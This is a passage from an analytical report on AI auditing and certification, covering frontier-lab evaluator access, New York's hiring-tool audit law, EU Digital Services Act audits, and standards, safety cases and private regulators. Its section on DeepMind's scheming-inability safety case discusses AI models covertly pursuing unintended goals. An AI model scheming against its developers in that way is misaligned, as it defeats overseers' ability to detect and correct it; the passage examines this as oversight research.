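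Each signatory can therefore set its own conditions. Anthropic published some of its own two weeks later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including how such tests go wrong, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also announced employee-like access for a METR team and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. These are serious commitments, but another signatory could choose weaker ones.

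The accord also doesn't create legally binding rules, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) points out. A company that ended its auditor's access would break a promise but no law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". This fits the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which the vice president praised, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The White House is still considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine.

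Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, with penalties for violations. The most important difference from the accord is that a developer can't opt out of the audit. Under a voluntary system, auditors learn most about the companies most willing to let them in, which may not be the ones with the worst practices.

Annual audits are better suited to the parts of a company that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining these thoroughly once or twice a year. They want a training run, a new release or a serious incident to trigger its own review, and software to monitor deployed systems continuously for changes in behavior. If METR's central estimate is right, a developer now makes as much progress between two annual audits as it used to make in two years. A January report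 might still describe the company's decision-making well in December, even if the company had since built a better model than any the report covered.

### Are there enough standards and auditors?

Opponents of compulsory audits can argue that there is no settled standard to audit against and that too few people know how to conduct one. If audits were required too early, firms that know little about AI could sell long, poor reports that satisfy the law. A bad audit may be worse than none because it can reassure people who ought to worry.

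The first half of this argument is largely correct. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against their own safety policies, the applicable law and the industry's best practice. Safety policies have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, because the company sets its own targets. Laws fill only some of the gaps. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI partially cover misuse and unintended behaviour and omit harms such as emotional dependence. Even a written threshold may not prevent disagreement, as happened with Anthropic's early warning threshold.

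But auditors can do useful work before a full standard exists. METR compared the public risk report with the private version without one. Checking whether a company's statements are true requires access and skill more than an agreed definition of safety, so a mandate could reasonably start with such checks. These audits would also help whoever writes the standard, because auditors who visit several companies learn which practices are common and which of them work.

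There is also a shortage of auditors. In 2026, the nonprofit METR published at least ten reviews, tests or assessments of leading developers, seven of which covered only Anthropic. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but not xAI or Nvidia, two of the accord's six companies. Other organisations do similar work, but the field relies so heavily on METR that it would struggle if METR made a serious mistake or lost a company's trust.

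Auditing these developers would take few people, however, compared with auditing hiring tools. If an assessment like METR's takes two and a half people eleven weeks, doing one at each of six companies would take three or four people a year. Auditing all four kinds of risk might take ten times as many, which is still only a few dozen. Money should not be the obstacle either. One AAL-2 audit for each of the six would cost perhaps $6 million a year, and METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though that money will also fund research.

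Finding the right few dozen people is harder. They must understand how developers train frontier models, and most people who do probably work for the developers, which can also offer auditors jobs at any time. Auditing organizations must also be able to protect what their staff learn. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but an auditor holding secrets from several developers would be a much more attractive target.

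Supporters of a mandate reply that it would create both the standard and the supply of auditors, because a fixed date such as 2028 gives firms a reason to start training them. There is some precedent in aviation. Brundage and colleagues point out that leaders of the early industry supported the 1926 American law that made certification compulsory, because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

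The delays to the EU's AI Act show the risk of relying on the date alone. The Act created demand for notified bodies, but a certifier could not enter the market until a public authority had approved it.

A mandate is therefore likely to bring in money and applicants, but someone still has to decide which applicants are good enough. California has started on this by providing for the state to designate independent verification organisations. AAL-2 seems a realistic aim for a law that takes effect in 2028 if auditors begin trial audits in 2027, since several developers have already allowed parts of such an audit. Requiring audits to detect deliberate deception by then would be much riskier, because AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on techniques that nobody has yet used on a whole company.

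## What happened when the law made algorithm audits compulsory?

Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028, but two other laws already require audits of algorithms. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, since July 2023. The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, came out at the end of 2024. The public record is now large enough to show how companies and auditors behave when audits are compulsory.

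### New York's rules for hiring tools

If the retail chain uses the ranking tool to fill jobs in New York City, Local Law 144 makes the chain, as the employer, responsible for complying. It may use the tool only if an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and it must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

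The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the rules on who may do the audit. The auditor must be independent and capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rules exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The auditor can still charge the employer or vendor a fee, and does not need accreditation.

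The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines the ratio as the selection rate for one category divided by the rate for the category that does best. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the calculation is:

- Selection rate for men: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40
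- Selection rate for women: 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30
- Impact ratio for women: 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The chain has to publish its ratio of 0.75 and can then keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination case.

The measure can reveal biases that a name swap would miss, such as a penalty for part-time work. The auditor can also calculate it from ordinary hiring records, without seeing the source code.

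It also has weaknesses that correct arithmetic can't fix. The law requires the ratio but not its confidence interval. With 100 men and 100 women, the 95% confidence interval for a ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so the gap could be due to chance. With 10,000 of each, it would run from 0.72 to 0.78.

The city also lets several employers rely on one audit of their combined records. Suppose the hospital's figures are the ones above, and the retail chain adds 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with the tool selecting 40% of each group. The combined ratio is then 0.998, so the published result doesn't show the hospital's problem.

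For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women do, the ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But the top 50 applications could still all come from men, and a recruiter may open only those.

Practitioners have raised similar problems. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law and found difficulties with the metrics, the reliability of the data and the groups the tests cover. They work for Eticas, which built software to help employers comply, so they know the tests well but also have a product to sell. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret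 it.

### An empty web page

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The study couldn't establish whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have used it in a way that the law does not cover, because Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the tool's output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule a person's conclusion. If the chain's recruiters say they give the ranking the same weight as the interview, the chain can decide that it doesn't need an audit. It doesn't have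 to disclose this decision, so its website looks the same as that of an employer that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.6 could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law did not apply, and the public would never see the figure.

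Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that opinions differed widely on who counts as a legitimate auditor and that auditors struggled to get data. They concluded that lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of the tools it covers.

Supporters of the law can fairly reply that it was the first of its kind, that it requires little, and that some of the missing audits were never due. The city could also easily fix the worst problem by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Failing to post a statement would then be a violation. The EU's AI Act already has a similar rule, which makes vendors register systems that they have exempted from the high-risk rules.

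### The city finds one, the state finds seventeen

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some may not be actual violations, and one company may account for several, but a few doubtful cases would not explain so large a gap.

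DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Waiting for complaints won't help much, because applicants seldom know that software ranked them.

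Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Better inspections would catch employers that openly advertise their use of AI but publish nothing. They would be less effective against employers that use it quietly, unless inspectors also ask for records.

### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

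The European Commission publishes a list of the services that must be audited under the DSA, so a missing report can be identified, whereas nobody could draw up such a list for New York. The list covers online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, compares the second round of reports and names the two listed services, Temu and XNXX, that had published nothing by December 2025.

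Article 37 of the DSA requires each of these services to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", as quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and in the last two cases the auditor must recommend how to comply. According to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, an auditor that can't reach an opinion on some point must explain why. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission can enforce the DSA against these services, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

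Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter.

Most of the auditors' overall opinions were negative, which makes the auditors look severe at first sight. KPMG, one of the auditors, counted 19 negative opinions among 23 services in the second round. Stripchat, a pornography site, got the only entirely positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. The first round was much the same. *From regulation to reality*, by KPMG authors in *Compact*, counts 18 of 19 reports as negative. KPMG's later chart shows 84%, or 16, probably because it lists two reports without an overall opinion separately.

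A single failed duty generally makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 50 duties and a platform has a 6% chance of failing each one independently, the chance of a clean report is 0.94^50, or about 5%. Readers therefore learn little from a negative overall opinion and more from the opinions on individual duties. Of these, 79% were positive in the second round, up from 72% in the first, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Some of the improvement may be real, but the second round included four new services, and KPMG's percentages seem to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion.

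KPMG's breakdown of the second round is more revealing:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect the privacy, safety and security of minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
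| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The auditors were toughest on a duty that they could check by looking at messages and dates. They rarely failed a platform on systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to people's mental health, though these risks were the main reason for having special rules for large platforms. The more likely explanation is that Articles 34 and 35, which contain the risk duties, don't say how good an assessment has to be, so auditors seldom had a clear ground for a negative opinion. A less likely one is that platforms are better at assessing these risks than at answering messages.

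### Marking the platform by its own definitions

Auditors mostly declined to work out for themselves what the law's vague duties require. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's report on Facebook copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added the company's own definitions where available. Under its contract with Facebook, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. So where the law requires Facebook to act on some complaints in a "timely" way, EY used the 72 hours that Facebook had chosen as the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, but with the DSA a legislature had meant to set the standard.

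On systemic risks, the auditors mainly checked procedures. Holznagel could not tell whether EY questioned YouTube's criteria for scoring its risks or assessed the risks itself. EY also stated that it expressed no opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte wrote something similar for TikTok and LinkedIn. This is a major exclusion because the audited services consist largely of recommendation algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four first-round reports on social media, also found inconsistent methods and no advanced tests of the algorithms.

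Even on simpler matters, the reports are hard to compare. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how auditors of eight platforms documented the duty to let users label their posts as advertising, and found large differences. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

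The auditors' defenders reasonably point out that in the first year nobody had audited such duties before, there were no benchmarks, and an accountant who invents a legal standard may get it wrong. The reports also made public things that outsiders had not known, such as that Facebook counts seven violations in a year as posting illegal content "frequently". Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* called the first round a step forward in accountability and transparency, which seems fair if the comparison is with having no reports.

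### No opinion while the Commission investigates

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. The Commission was investigating both companies. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on the main risk duties. The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes the large accounting firms, had advised its members to withhold an opinion in many such cases.

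The stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects the firms also fear liability if they call a platform compliant and the Commission later disagrees. Both concerns are understandable, but Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the obstacle. An auditor could give an opinion on the evidence it has and say that the Commission may know more.

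The Commission has since reached its own conclusions on several of these companies:

- In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and mitigate the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).
- In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok. It concerns the recommendation feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).
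- On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that this risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

TikTok and Meta can still contest these findings. None of the three cases shows that an auditor was wrong, because the first-round auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties. A parent or shopper who wanted an independent view of these platforms still had to wait for the Commission, as they did before the audits.

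### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting showed that the same law allowed a tougher audit. The Commission was investigating X too, but FTI gave opinions anyway, and two of them, on assessing and reducing systemic risks, were negative. X had told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, then failed to produce it. FTI also ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions to check whether they were as clear as the law requires. The auditor accounts for the difference in willingness to give an opinion, but some of the difference in results may well be because X was less compliant than other platforms.

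X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation and legal uncertainty. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, which gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, X then received no negative opinion on any individual duty, but its overall opinion was still negative because of the open investigations. Days after that round of reports appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

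Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Doing so is legal and can be healthy, and other EU audit rules require it from time to time. But since platforms choose and pay their auditors, other audit firms will have noticed that the one hardest on its client was replaced.

### The 2026 reports

Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the latest reports on 1 December, when some had yet to appear, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The clearest change concerns children. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their own practices with them. Snapchat, for example, added the risk that criminals recruit children through its service.

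FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub argues that checking every visitor's age would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks. An auditor can therefore keep a client it criticises, but it has no power to make the client act on its findings.

### Would better auditors have helped?

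In New York, the quality of the auditors made little difference. Even the best auditor would have calculated the same ratio, and no auditor can examine a tool if its owner never commissions an audit. The main faults were in enforcement and in the standard, which has no pass mark and lets employers decide whether it applies to them. Before the law took effect, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) had warned in *Outsider Oversight* that audits need a good way to identify whom to audit, as well as independence, access, clear standards and published results.

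In Europe, better auditors would have helped a good deal. Articles 34 and 35 are vague, which is the legislators' fault, but FTI worked with the same articles and still reached conclusions. The Commission is also partly to blame. According to Albert, as of December 2025 it had not said whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation, and as long as it tolerates the practice, a cautious firm has little reason to stop. But the Commission also conducts its own investigations and can impose fines big enough to matter to a large company, so a weak audit does less damage than it would in New York.

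The Commission could write guidelines on chatbots, as it did on minors. Those on minors gave companies and auditors a more definite standard without a new law, and companies began using them within about a year. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI will have to commission yearly audits of it. Unless someone first specifies what a good assessment of a chatbot's risks contains, the auditor may again copy out the law and ask the company what it means.

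## Can one standard fit many different uses?

New York's hiring law and the Digital Services Act both failed, the first by prescribing a ratio that is easy to calculate but can hide bias, and the second by leaving its main duties vague.

Whoever writes a standard for the ranking tool faces the same choice. Suppose the standard requires a recruiter to read every application before rejecting it. If each takes three minutes, a hospital with 400 applicants for nursing posts needs 20 hours. A retail chain with 60,000 applicants before Christmas needs 3,000 hours, so its recruiters would probably click through the applications without reading them. If the standard asks only for "appropriate human oversight", both buyers can comply sensibly, but a company whose recruiter glances at the list once a week can also claim to comply.

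### Three ways to write a requirement

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage at which they intervene. A rule can prescribe how a company acts, set the result it must achieve, or require it to plan and manage its own controls.

| Kind of requirement | Example for the ranking tool | What the certifier has to judge | How a careless vendor could still pass |
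|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed means | A recruiter reads every application before rejecting it | Whether this happens | Recruiters open each file for two seconds |
| Required result | A change of name moves fewer than 1% of applications by more than ten places | Whether the sample and the measurement are sound | The tool marks down part-time work, which a name swap doesn't detect |
| Required management | The vendor works out whom the tool could harm, plans against it and checks that the plan works | Whether the analysis and the plan are good enough | A long analysis leaves out nurses with foreign diplomas |

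Rules that prescribe means work best when companies are similar and their technology changes slowly. Rules that require results work when the outcome is easy to measure. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management requirements when neither condition holds, because the company then knows far more than the regulator about what would help. But less precise criteria are harder to enforce consistently, and a friendly inspector can more easily read them in the company's favour.

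AI tools differ between vendors and change every month, so a standard that prescribes methods goes out of date quickly. Some of the tools' results are easy to measure, such as the effect of swapping an applicant's name, and others are hard to measure, such as whether the hospital hired better nurses. A good standard for the ranking tool would therefore combine requirements about methods with requirements about results.

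Food safety regulators have long done this. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to analyse their own hazards and choose their own controls, and added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Laboratory tests alone would not have been enough, because inspectors can sample only a little of the meat and some of it ships before the results arrive. However, a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's powers, partly because they counted bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant. A vendor whose tool fails because of a supplier's language model could make a similar complaint. But the failure harms the rejected nurse whoever caused it, so a certifier should still count it against the tool.

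China also mixes these kinds of standard. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that prescribes a library of at least 10,000 keywords and sets results that models must achieve. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The two limits work well together, because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. Compliance is easy to check, but the standard's effect on the quality and cost of the models is unknown.

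Requirements to plan can also backfire. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company expects that studying its own operations has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million and a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix. The expected gain is $100,000 and the expected cost is $200,000, so the company does better by not looking. A vendor that must fix every bias it finds has the same reason not to test its system on applications from nurses who trained abroad. The standard should therefore name the groups that the vendor has to test, even if it lets the vendor choose how to fix any bias.

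### The same tool for two buyers

The simplest way to allow for context is to narrow the certificate's scope, but someone still has to decide what the tool must achieve within that scope.

With a sector profile, those decisions are made once for a whole sector, such as nurse hiring, by filling in the general standard's test cases, measures and limits. The American standards agency NIST uses "profile" in roughly this sense for adaptations of its AI risk framework. Hospitals, nurses' associations and regulators can write the profile together, so a vendor can't pick the limits that suit its product. Profiles need updating, though. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, found in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that more detailed certificates tend to have shorter useful lives. A profile that lists foreign nursing diplomas,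 for example, has to be revised whenever a country renames them.

Risk tiers adjust how much evidence the certifier demands. Carmakers set such tiers by asking how severe a harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and whether someone could still prevent it. A nurse badly chosen with the ranking tool can hurt patients, but for harm to applicants, the chain could well belong in a higher tier than the hospital. The chain exposes 60,000 applicants to the tool and nobody reads most of the rejected applications, while the hospital exposes 400 and a recruiter reads every application. A tier based only on the software would not reflect this difference, since both buyers use the same version. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection when he vetoed an AI bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he thought the bill's standards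 depended on the size of the model and took too little account of whether anyone used it in high-risk settings.

A certifier could reasonably set these terms for the two buyers:

| | Hospital | Retail chain | The same for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Nursing applications, including foreign diplomas | Shop applications, including short work histories | The tester chooses cases that the vendor has not seen |
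| Human check | A recruiter reads every application before rejecting it | A recruiter reads a random sample of the rejections every week | The recruiter can overrule the tool and records each time this happens |
| Retests | Before each new version | Before each new version, and once during the Christmas season | A failed retest suspends the certificate |

Even a fixed limit may need restating to suit different uses. Ten places is a large move on a list of 400 and a tiny one on a list of 60,000, so the current name-swap rule is far stricter for the chain. A fairer common rule would require that fewer than 1% of the applicants the tool puts forward for interview drop out when testers change their names. This would protect a nurse and a shop assistant equally, whatever the length of the list.

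The strength of the evidence shouldn't vary with the buyer's size either. If the tool puts forward only 120 nurses a year at this hospital, a test of all of them that finds no errors supports a limit of about 2.5%, by the rule of three. The hospital could pool its applications with those of similar hospitals to reach the 300 needed for a 1% limit, or accept a certificate that states 2.5%.

### A safety case

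If a use is too unusual for a profile, the vendor can write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases suit regulators that set goals and let each company show how it meets them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), they became common in industries such as energy and transport, where assurance had traditionally meant following design rules.

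For the hospital, the main claim might be that version 4.2 rejects qualified nurses no more often than recruiters did without it. The vendor then has to argue, with evidence for each step, that its test applications resemble the hospital's real ones, that "qualified" has a sensible definition and that recruiters will use the list as intended. The reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might fail, such as software that drops tables when it reads CVs.

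*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "comparative" for an argument that a system is no worse than a baseline. Such arguments are useful when nobody can agree on an absolute limit, but they can hide harm to one group. Suppose 1,000 qualified nurses apply, 100 of whom trained abroad. Recruiters working alone would wrongly reject 80 nurses, including 10 who trained abroad. With the tool, they wrongly reject 60, including 20 who trained abroad. The tool cuts wrongful rejections by a quarter but doubles the error rate for foreign-trained nurses from 10% to 20%. The chain may use a different baseline from the hospital, but neither should be able to offset a loss for one group with a gain for another.

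A vendor that writes its own argument tends to collect support for a conclusion it has already reached. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends outside reviewers as a defence against this bias, but notes that they usually arrive near the end. It therefore proposes that vendors search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) from the beginning and document the search in the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers developers a checklist of doubts to answer, including whether they have looked for evidence against their own claim. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already taken. They also criticise AI developers for treating the safety case as a justification at release, whereas other industries start it during design and maintain it until they retire the system.

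A safety case is the most flexible of these tools and the hardest for the certifier to assess, because it requires judging an argument as well as a number. It makes sense for a new kind of medical AI or a frontier model. For a hiring tool that thousands of companies use in much the same way, a profile would be cheaper and harder to evade with a persuasive argument.

### When a narrow claim sounds broad

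In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the top-level claim was very broad, while the case seemed intended to cover only severe harm from misaligned goals. It was unclear whether the case also covered harm from a person misusing a scheming model or from an ordinary mistake.

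The safety case also did not define "severe harm", or specify whether the "model" included its tools, memory and guardrails. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. It did not state what behaviour would invalidate it, even though the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities and the company was working to improve some of them.

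The reviewers also challenged the premise that an AI would need great stealth to do severe harm. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and to a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The first example is good, but the second falls short of the $1 billion in losses that the reviewers had adopted as a threshold for severe harm. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case, since they could not have found any of this otherwise, but they could not tell whether the company had relied on it to release the model or meant it only as research.

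A buyer can assume that a certificate covers more uses than were tested. If a vendor's website shows a "Certified AI" badge, a hospital may think the system was tested on nursing applicants when it was tested only on shop applicants. This can happen even if the vendor has not lied and states the correct scope elsewhere on the site. The scheme should therefore require vendors to show the certified use beside the badge, for example "Certified for ranking shop applicants, version 4.2, until June 2027". It should also require a short list of important exclusions, because a hospital will notice "not tested on nursing applications" sooner than it will notice that a description omits nursing.

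Official approval of auditors adds to the risk, because people could assume that the state also approves of every tool an auditor has passed. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, argued in a letter about a California bill that a state's designation of an auditor can itself convey credibility to customers, courts and the public.

### A market for regulators

A profile still fixes the tests as well as the goal, and the tests may become outdated faster than a committee can revise them. Hadfield and Clark propose separating the goal from the tests. The government would set the outcomes, as numbers or principles, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch later. The private regulators would compete on cost and method, while the government audited their results and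 could suspend or revoke their licences. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

The proposal answers the complaints that governments lack the skill to write technical rules for AI and revise them quickly enough, and that industry committees have more of the skill but no mandate to make political choices. Hadfield and Clark compare the safety standards for riverboat boilers that a private institute developed in 1836 with an ISO report on bias in AI. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so engineers could be left to work out how to prevent explosions. But people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment of applicants, and legislatures and courts normally settle such disputes.

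Under this system, the government might set a limit on how many qualified applicants from each group a hiring tool may wrongly reject. One private regulator could rerun old applications through the tool, while another monitored live rankings with its own software. If the second regulator caught more errors for less money, it would win customers without a change in the law.

The obvious objection is that vendors will choose the most lenient regulator. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. Like AIUC's insurance, this would do little about harms that never lead to a claim. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such frameworks, predicts a "race to the top" among competing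 verifiers. This seems likely only if customers want strict verifiers and can recognise them, and a vendor that needs a certificate quickly may not want a strict or unpredictable one.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how the government could reward private regulators for careful work. In their model, careful work costs a regulator one unit more than careless work, and AI companies see which kind they face before deciding whether to behave safely. If careful regulators are good enough at catching unsafe behaviour to deter it, three ways of paying them give different results:

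- With a flat payment of *g*, a careful regulator earns *g* − 1 and a careless one earns *g*, so carelessness pays.
- With a bounty for each unsafe company caught, careful regulators scare companies into behaving safely and then have nobody to catch. They lose money and stop being careful.
- With a payment that regulators lose if they miss unsafe behaviour, a careful one earns *g* − 1 and a careless one earns nothing. Careful work pays whenever *g* is greater than 1.

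The third method depends on the government finding out what regulators missed. Suppose a regulator earns $50,000 for each hiring tool it checks, a careful check costs it an extra $10,000, and every tool that gets a careless check has a fault. If the only penalty is the lost fee, the government must recheck more than 20% of the tools before careful work pays. If the regulator would also lose a licence worth $500,000, rechecking 2% is enough. But careful regulators miss faults too, so revoking a licence after a single miss would drive out careful regulators as well as careless ones.

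Bova and colleagues also match each company with a regulator instead of letting it shop around, so their model leaves out the behaviour that critics fear most. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger but argue that a government can watch five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and that competitors will report each other for cheating. They cite credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning of what happens without such oversight.

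Their answer is persuasive for hiring tools, because a government can rerun applications and count the errors. It is much weaker for catastrophic risks. For AI that might help someone build a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether a regulator's tests warrant "high confidence" in a model. The group would have to judge methods rather than results, because a government can't wait for attacks to happen. There may also be too few frontier developers to keep several regulators in business. According to Fathom, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would nevertheless use competing licensed verifiers for catastrophic risk, with one public standard and licences that the government could revoke.

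### One standard for every country?

The ranking tool's vendor may sell in California, Germany and Japan, and would like one test to cover all three. The Business Software Alliance made this argument against the California bill, which lets the state designate AI auditors and became law in September 2026. The association wanted the state to build on international standards and accreditation. It also argued that audit methods vary with the system and its use, and that California might favour some methods before anyone knew which were best. OpenAI belongs to the association but supported the law, according to Xinhua, while urging Congress to adopt national safety requirements.

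The state's defenders reply that agreement could take a very long time. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes him as saying that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. Hadfield and Clark write that an attempt to harmonise medical-device rules across countries began in 1992 and failed after 20 years. The association's complaint also weakened before the law passed, because amendments removed a planned state commission on AI standards and the bill told officials to align with existing frameworks "to the extent practicable".

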